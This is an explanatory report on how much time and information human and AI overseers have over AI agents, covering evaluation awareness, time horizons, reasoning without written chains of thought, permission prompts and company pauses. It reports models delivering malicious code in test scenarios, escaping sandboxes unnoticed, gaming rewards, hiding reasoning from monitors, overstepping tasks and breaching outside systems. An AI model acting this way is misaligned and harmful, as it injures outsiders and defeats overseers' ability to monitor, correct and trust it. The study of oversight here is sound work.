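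A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its behaviour. This can have the opposite effect, because the model may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they placed eight models in 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, but in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

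Newer Claude models attacked in at most 1 per cent of runs, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the Institute cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. More runs of the same scenarios would not show which explanation is right, because both would lead to few attacks.

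GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in these scenarios, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might behave differently where the obstacles were smaller.

In a replay of a real incident, everything before the saved point really happened, so it contains none of the slips that give an invented scenario away. Everything after that point is still simulated, and some models notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July run because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Overseers also can't replay an incident until they know about it, and "How overseers use their time in practice" describes how late some were discovered.

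Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 wrote that a maintainer was simulated, but the maintainer was a real person.

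## How faster models and hidden reasoning reduce the advantage

Investigators could spend weeks replaying one decision by Mythos 5. An overseer who has to approve a model's work as it arrives has much less time. The time they need depends on how far ahead of them the model is, and researchers have found two ways to express that lead as a length of time.

### How long an expert needs to win

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it outperforms most experts at most thinking tasks when each expert has time t per task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures better than an expert who gets one second to look. A one-hour AGI has to beat experts at exams and most office work, and a one-month AGI has to beat them at founding a company or writing an operating system.

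The time limit, t, applies only to the experts, and the system can run for any length of time. So t is a rough estimate of how long an overseer would need to match the system. An expert given a day for each task might still outperform a one-hour AGI. If a system is a t-AGI for every t, no amount of extra time would let one person match it, though a group might. Ngo therefore also defines a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats eight billion people working for a year.

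Ngo also expects the first systems that match experts on tasks of length 100t to be far better than any human on tasks of length t. If he is right, quick approvals will stop being useful long before careful reviews do.

A commenter objected that what an expert can do in a second depends on years of earlier thought. The physicist Ed Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time. After spending a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, the commenter could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser. Ngo replied that the month of study is part of the task, which makes it a one-month task.

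They also disagreed about whether tasks of the same length are similarly hard for AI. The commenter thought a language model would be able to summarise an enormous book long before it could do a month of original lidar research. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be shorter than the commenter did.

The lidar example suggests that a time limit per answer leaves out time spent preparing to check answers. An overseer who pauses a model for a month to study how its plans work may check every later plan faster. But the commenter doubted that this works for language models and applied the chimpanzee argument to them, guessing that if GPT-4 could not answer a question in five minutes, it probably could not answer it in 1,000 years.

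### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure that is easier to test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers time skilled people on many tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results:

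P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 24-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, but the model may finish it in minutes.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough. Of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that horizons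 would pass 100 hours by the end of the year and doubted that her colleagues could build tasks to measure this.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article says the time horizon is doubling every four months, faster than the little less than two doublings a year that Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 57 hours by November. This extrapolation gives an idea of how long a person might need to redo a late-2026 model's work on a software task.

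The length of a horizon is uncertain even when there are enough tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent however they were calculated. But people work at very different speeds, and a systematic error as large as that variation would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

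Doubling the time a task takes people also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

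The measure may also stop making sense for very long tasks. Cotra points out that one person has to debug a program in a single stretch, while a team can divide up a month's work. A test of a hundred simple sums takes a child nearly an hour, but it is a hundred half-minute tasks. If most long projects are like this, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could do projects of any size, and giving people more time would never put them ahead of the agents. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team needs, which would leave out work that people can do in parallel.

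### Whether people still pull ahead with more time

A horizon gives the length of task a model can handle, but an overseer also needs to know whether people or models gain more from an extra hour. In 2024, people clearly gained more. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the seven problems in RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. When experts and AI agents each had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

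The agents could try out solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from each further hour. An overseer who gave those agents two hours and took eight would have outperformed them, while one who also took two hours would have done much worse than them.

These agents used models that are now two years old. If time horizons are a good guide, the point where people overtake agents has since moved well past eight hours for work that a program can score. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, on tasks of this kind. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

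People still do better on some work that has no automatic score. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

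Much of oversight is this second kind of work, so extra hours may still help a person a lot. The same results are less encouraging for AI overseers, which would have to make such judgements themselves. Repeating RE-Bench's design on judgement tasks, with 2, 8 and 32 hours for both people and AI systems, would show whether people's lead on those tasks grows with time.

### Writing faster than anyone can read

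Before judging a model's work, a person has to read it. *Making agents fast* (Alderson, 2026), a guide to speeding up AI agents, uses 100 tokens a second as an illustrative output speed. At that speed, a model writes 360,000 tokens, or about 270,000 English words, in an hour. In a 2019 review of reading studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that the average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute. A person reading at that rate would need about 19 hours to read an hour of the model's output.

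Specialized hardware can run models much faster. In August 2025, the chip company Cerebras was already offering OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B at about 3,000 tokens a second.

| Tokens per second | Words written in an hour | Hours to read them | Working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270,000 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 million | 190 | 4.7 |
| 3,000 | 8.1 million | 570 | 14 |

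For one reader to keep up, the overseer would have to slow the model to about 5.3 tokens a second, whatever its normal speed. The slowdown factor equals the number of hours it takes to read one hour of the model's output. Even at the reduced speed, the reader would have no time to check anything.

A model's speed varies enormously between the companies that serve it, according to Alderson, and each company's service slows down when it is busy. OpenAI also sells a cheaper "flex" service and a "fast" one alongside its standard service. The thinking budget often affects the total time more than these differences do, since a fast service with the maximum budget takes far longer to finish than a slow service with a small budget.

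Agents also spend much of their time on things other than generating text. In Alderson's illustrative example, a task takes 60 seconds, and the model generates text for 24 of them. The other 36 seconds are spent starting up, running tools, and suspending and resuming the agent around a request for human approval. Doubling the model's speed cuts the task to 48 seconds, which makes the agent only 1.25 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, slowing the model tenfold would stretch the task to 276 seconds, 4.6 times its original length.

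### What speed costs the overseer

An overseer can spend as long reviewing one output from a fast model as from a slow one, because a finished plan stays the same while someone reads it, and an overseer who holds the weights can keep the model paused. But pausing a faster model for an hour gives up more work. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would have written 360,000 tokens in that hour, and one that writes 1,000 a second would have written 3.6 million.

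Review also takes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. If someone takes five minutes to approve the action in Alderson's example, the whole task takes 360 seconds, and the review accounts for 83 per cent of that time. If everything except the review became ten times as fast, the task would take 306 seconds and the review would account for 98 per cent. The review would be as good as before, but a company that wanted to finish sooner would have little else to cut.

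A faster agent also produces more actions to review per hour. Suppose an agent takes 360 actions an hour, an AI monitor flags one in 100 of them, and a person spends five minutes on each flag. The reviewer then needs 18 minutes for every hour the agent runs. If the agent runs ten times faster, the reviewer needs three hours. A single reviewer could then keep up only if the monitor flagged no more than one action in 300, and a monitor that flags a smaller share of actions will usually miss more of the harmful ones.

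An AI overseer can avoid most of this if it runs on the same hardware as the agent. If a monitor writes two tokens of analysis for every token the agent writes, moving both to chips that are ten times as fast keeps the ratio at two to one. The monitor also has a small advantage, because a language model can read finished text in parallel but has to write one token at a time. The ratio changes only if the developer puts the agent on fast chips and leaves the monitor on slow ones, or cuts the monitor's budget to save money.

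So speed mostly weakens the human part of oversight, which Leong wanted to protect by spacing a superintelligence's actions about a month apart.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Slowing or pausing a model gives the overseer more time to examine what it has produced so far. For reasoning models, this has included the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. An overseer can read a plan there and stop the model before it acts. If the model decides without writing anything down, the overseer can still pause it but can examine only the numbers inside the network.

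UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models AISI had tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes or less.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a separate estimate that covers more kinds of task. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) Astra was given 37 benchmarks, mostly with an instruction to begin its reply with the final answer. The table shows some of the results beside those of GPT-5.5, which had slightly different instructions.

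| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The look-up task is a good example of serial work because each answer determines where the model looks next. Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without an error.

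Turning these scores into a time horizon was difficult because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks alone put the horizon at two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead.

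A reader questioned the imaginary benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks does affect the estimate. Using only one, with 32-hour tasks, would give 1.6 hours. The researchers settled on a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Astra can also use extra computation that leaves no written reasoning to read. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, its score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate. On one test of strategic scheming, adding the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered the score by 14 points, so the effect varies by task.

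Readers of the estimate disagreed about how dangerous this is. One argued that a person needs only four minutes to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model on a long task can repeat such thoughts any number of times. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan an escape past good monitors, if the company running them is competent. Reliability favours the second view, because a long hidden plan needs many steps to go right, and Astra's horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was only a minute and a half with the imaginary benchmarks included.

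### Why the reasoning is disappearing

Ordinary progress seems to be a large part of the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models got better at reasoning without writing as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and some changes of architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

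An earlier OpenAI study found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that further training and longer thinking made them worse at it. That was good news for oversight, but it has been partly reversed, because recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to. They still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, and UK AISI's tests suggest that longer thinking still makes control harder. How often models leave content out without being told to is unknown.

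Developers have reported the same decline. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

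In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how this kind of oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties such oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### What a monitor loses

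The suite of tasks used for Astra's estimate also tests models as monitors, and directly measures how much written reasoning helps them. Astra read records of AI agents, some of which were carrying out sabotage, and had to give its verdict immediately. With the threshold set to flag 1.5 per cent of innocent records, Astra caught 54 per cent of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions, and 99 per cent when it also saw their reasoning. GPT-5.5 is a much more capable monitor but did about the same, catching 56 per cent from actions alone and 99 per cent with the reasoning.

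*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a weak monitor more computation helps it oversee a stronger agent, and that the extra computation helps more when the monitor can see the agent's reasoning. So when the reasoning is hidden, the monitor does worse at the start and gains less from each addition of computation.

Their study offers a partial remedy, in which a developer replaces a strong model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model can reach similar ability while writing down more of its reasoning, though it uses more computation in total. The extra thinking time goes to the model being overseen, which keeps the capability gap smaller and gives the overseer more to read.

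Monitoring a model's actions without seeing its reasoning still works in many cases. UK AISI tested this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

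Hidden reasoning limits some kinds of replay more than others. An overseer can still restore a model to a point before it acted, run it repeatedly, and count how often it attacks, because that count depends only on the model's actions. But resampling a chain of thought requires written sentences to restart from. If the model decides before it writes the first word, the overseer can change the question and rerun the model, but can't find the step in the reasoning where the decision went wrong.

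## How overseers use their time in practice

Few people who supervise AI agents can replay their decisions thousands of times. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly supervise it by answering permission prompts. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default waited for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could think about each prompt for as long as they wanted.

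### How people supervise coding agents

Users seem to take very little of that time. They approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless and should be approved.

A controlled study is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, and once in each session the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

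People reject proposals more often when the decision is larger. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Many of them may want something different, so this doesn't show that they spot more dangers. But a plan suits a slow reviewer better than individual prompts do. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each uses 50 minutes, but never has long enough on any one prompt to work out what the agent is trying to do. In the same 50 minutes, they could read one or two plans thoroughly.

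By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Experienced users let AI agents run without approvals more often than new users do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, looks at how much freedom people give its agents. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). For people with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure is over 40 per cent (*Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*, a wiki page on the study). These experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for beginners.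 (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops.) They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though the study notes that some may just be changing the default settings to suit themselves.

Overseers have much less time to step in than to approve an action. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, and an overseer who wants to stop a bad command has to notice it before it runs. In the longest turns, the problem is staying attentive. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes in October. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, and hardly anyone could watch closely for that long.

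### Letting a model do the approving

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to an automatic check, which it made the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. Researchers gave this check the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 (89 per cent). The published totals also show how often the testers and the check made the same decision.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
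|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, as AI judges on a panel do.

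Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. The first stage gives an instant verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second takes longer to reason about whatever the first has blocked and can release it. In an early version, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

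Some increase in misses was likely, since the second stage can only release actions and never block new ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. More reasoning may have given it more chances to find something that looked like consent.

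Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour automatic approval. Business customers who use it complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although this may be partly because keen users adopt it soonest. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

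### Oversight needed and oversight done

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The paper also distinguishes the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, which includes their expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. An organisation can leave much of its capacity unused because of cost or negligence. Most of the testers approved the dangerous command even though they had the capacity to read it.

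Slowing or pausing a model gives overseers more capacity but doesn't reduce the amount of oversight needed. Chan and colleagues study how the gap between the two could change when AI companies use AI for their own research. It could widen because AI systems doing research produce more experiments and code per hour, people who no longer do the work lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It could narrow because AI systems leave extensive records, can help with monitoring, and free people from routine work. However, people might use the hours they save to speed up development, which would increase the need for oversight.

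Companies could measure the effect of extra review time directly by recording how much review each piece of AI-written work received and whether it later proved defective. Suppose defects turn up later in 4 per cent of the changes that got a five-minute review and in 1 per cent of similar changes that got an hour. The extra 55 minutes would then prevent three defects in every 100 changes. The changes would have to be similar because reviewers spend longest on the hardest cases. Chan and colleagues rate this measurement as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Tracking how researchers spend their time is easier, but it would count an hour of inattentive approval the same as an hour of careful reading.

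### Incidents that took months to come to light

The records of recent incidents show how long a harmful action can go unnoticed or unreported.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model enters an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test | January 2026 | Anthropic finds it in August | About 7 months |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | The government learns of it in September | About 3 months |
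| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic tells the police on 7 October | 81 days |

The false tip came from an exercise in which Haiku made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page for unsolved murders, it filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them; CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The 81 days include any time Anthropic spent investigating after it discovered the tip, so Anthropic may have noticed it sooner.

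The Medicare breach also had minor direct effects, according to Australia's prime minister, who nevertheless called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Anthropic found the January incident by searching old records, and only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted the review described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The review missed a fourth because the search had overlooked some transcripts with internet access. Anthropic noticed those transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity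 incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed all of those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person would have needed nearly 400 working years to do that review. Running many copies of a model made the search possible, but the January transcript had been available for about six months before anyone looked for this kind of incident.

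According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after they finished. If reviewers read one transcript in 20, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing an incident that appears in only one transcript.

### What a pause before the action would have required

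Anyone who saw the AI agent about to send the police its made-up murder tip would have stopped it within seconds. But software would first have had to hold back the form containing the tip, detect that it was going to a real organisation, and pass it to a reviewer who knew what the exercise allowed.

The difficulty is choosing which actions to hold. Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 web forms a day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each would need 83 hours to review them all. Claude Code's check had a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent on staff traffic. If an automatic check flagged harmless forms at the same rate, the person would have about 40 forms to read, which would take 20 minutes.

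In August, Anthropic added a check of this kind to its cybersecurity evaluations. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped Haiku, because Haiku's task included using real web pages. The check would also have needed a rule about forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four groups. In one, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and in another it bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of these cases, according to a Korean summary of its report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). It also points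 out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so good instructions can't replace checks.

### When waiting does harm

Some work cannot wait for a careful reviewer. In its 2025 *Global Threat Report*, the security company CrowdStrike measured how long criminals who had broken into one computer took to move to another on the same network. The average in 2024 was 48 minutes, and the fastest took 51 seconds. If an AI defender needed a person's approval for each step, and each approval took five minutes, the fastest intruder would reach a second computer before the first approval arrived. Ten approvals in a row would take 50 minutes, which is too slow to stop even an average intruder.

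The overseer can do some of the thinking in advance. For example, a company could decide that its AI defender may disconnect any suspicious computer immediately, because people can reconnect it later, but must wait for permission before deleting anything. This works for attacks that someone has foreseen. In an unfamiliar attack, the overseer has to choose between acting without much thought and letting the intruder continue.

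Slow progress can do harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a year's delay will lead to many deaths. He still argues for slowing down.

### Pauses by whole companies

AI companies have already paused or reversed their own work several times. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one, and had found ways to earn rewards without doing the work properly. Anthropic resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks because the model might otherwise have learned them again.

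In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it had been producing new ones faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged problems, but the people who had to judge each flag were falling behind. During the freeze, the company rebuilt its review process and found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. The pause worked because the company used it to work on a specific backlog. Even so, it found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms.

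In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model.

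*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after the false tip and similar cases. Access will stay off until the company confirms its security and monitoring measures. This protects outsiders but may make the evaluations less informative, because models sometimes detect that the internet they are using is simulated.

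In the largest pause, which Amodei announced on 30 November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

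### Paying for time when competitors do not

The six-week delay may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of Amodei's measures and of a longer waiting period that he wants governments to require. Lifland (2026) gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
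|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

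The six-week delay has a net effect of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues during it. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, when that model would start helping to build the next. The longer wait is a generous case, in which the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland says the uncertainty is high and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

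These figures measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much time overseers gain. Anthropic's security staff still get six weeks to protect the weights before the new model exists. If they finish in that time, the delay will have helped even if the rest of the field hardly slows down.

Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of that lead unless its rivals also slowed down.

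A commenter on that post set out the case against stopping alone. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if your company builds powerful AI first, and a 60 per cent chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping while rivals continue would then lower the chance from 80 to 60 per cent.

A short delay is a different bet, because the company may still finish first. Suppose the delay raises the company's own chance of a good outcome from 80 to 85 per cent, and that without the delay it would certainly have finished first. If p is the chance that the delay lets a rival overtake it, the delay is worthwhile when

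0.85(1 − p) + 0.60p > 0.80

which means that p must be below 20 per cent. If the delay raises the company's own chance only to 81 per cent, p must be below about 5 per cent. So the argument depends on how much safety each week buys, and nobody has measured that.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can also change what its rivals do. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then take much more interest in the practice. If this works for delays, the first company to delay eventually loses less by waiting, because others start to wait too. The evidence is his own account of recruiting, and competitors can copy a safety test far more easily than a six-week delay.

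He also thinks researchers could use the extra time to study how current models deceive, cheat and carry out cyber attacks. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. Now researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

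Lifland thinks a year or two is far too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

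Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company is really waiting. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Someone replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators, such as METR's staff, roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants the law to require every leading company to do the same. A company could then verify that a rival had stopped before deciding whether to stop too.
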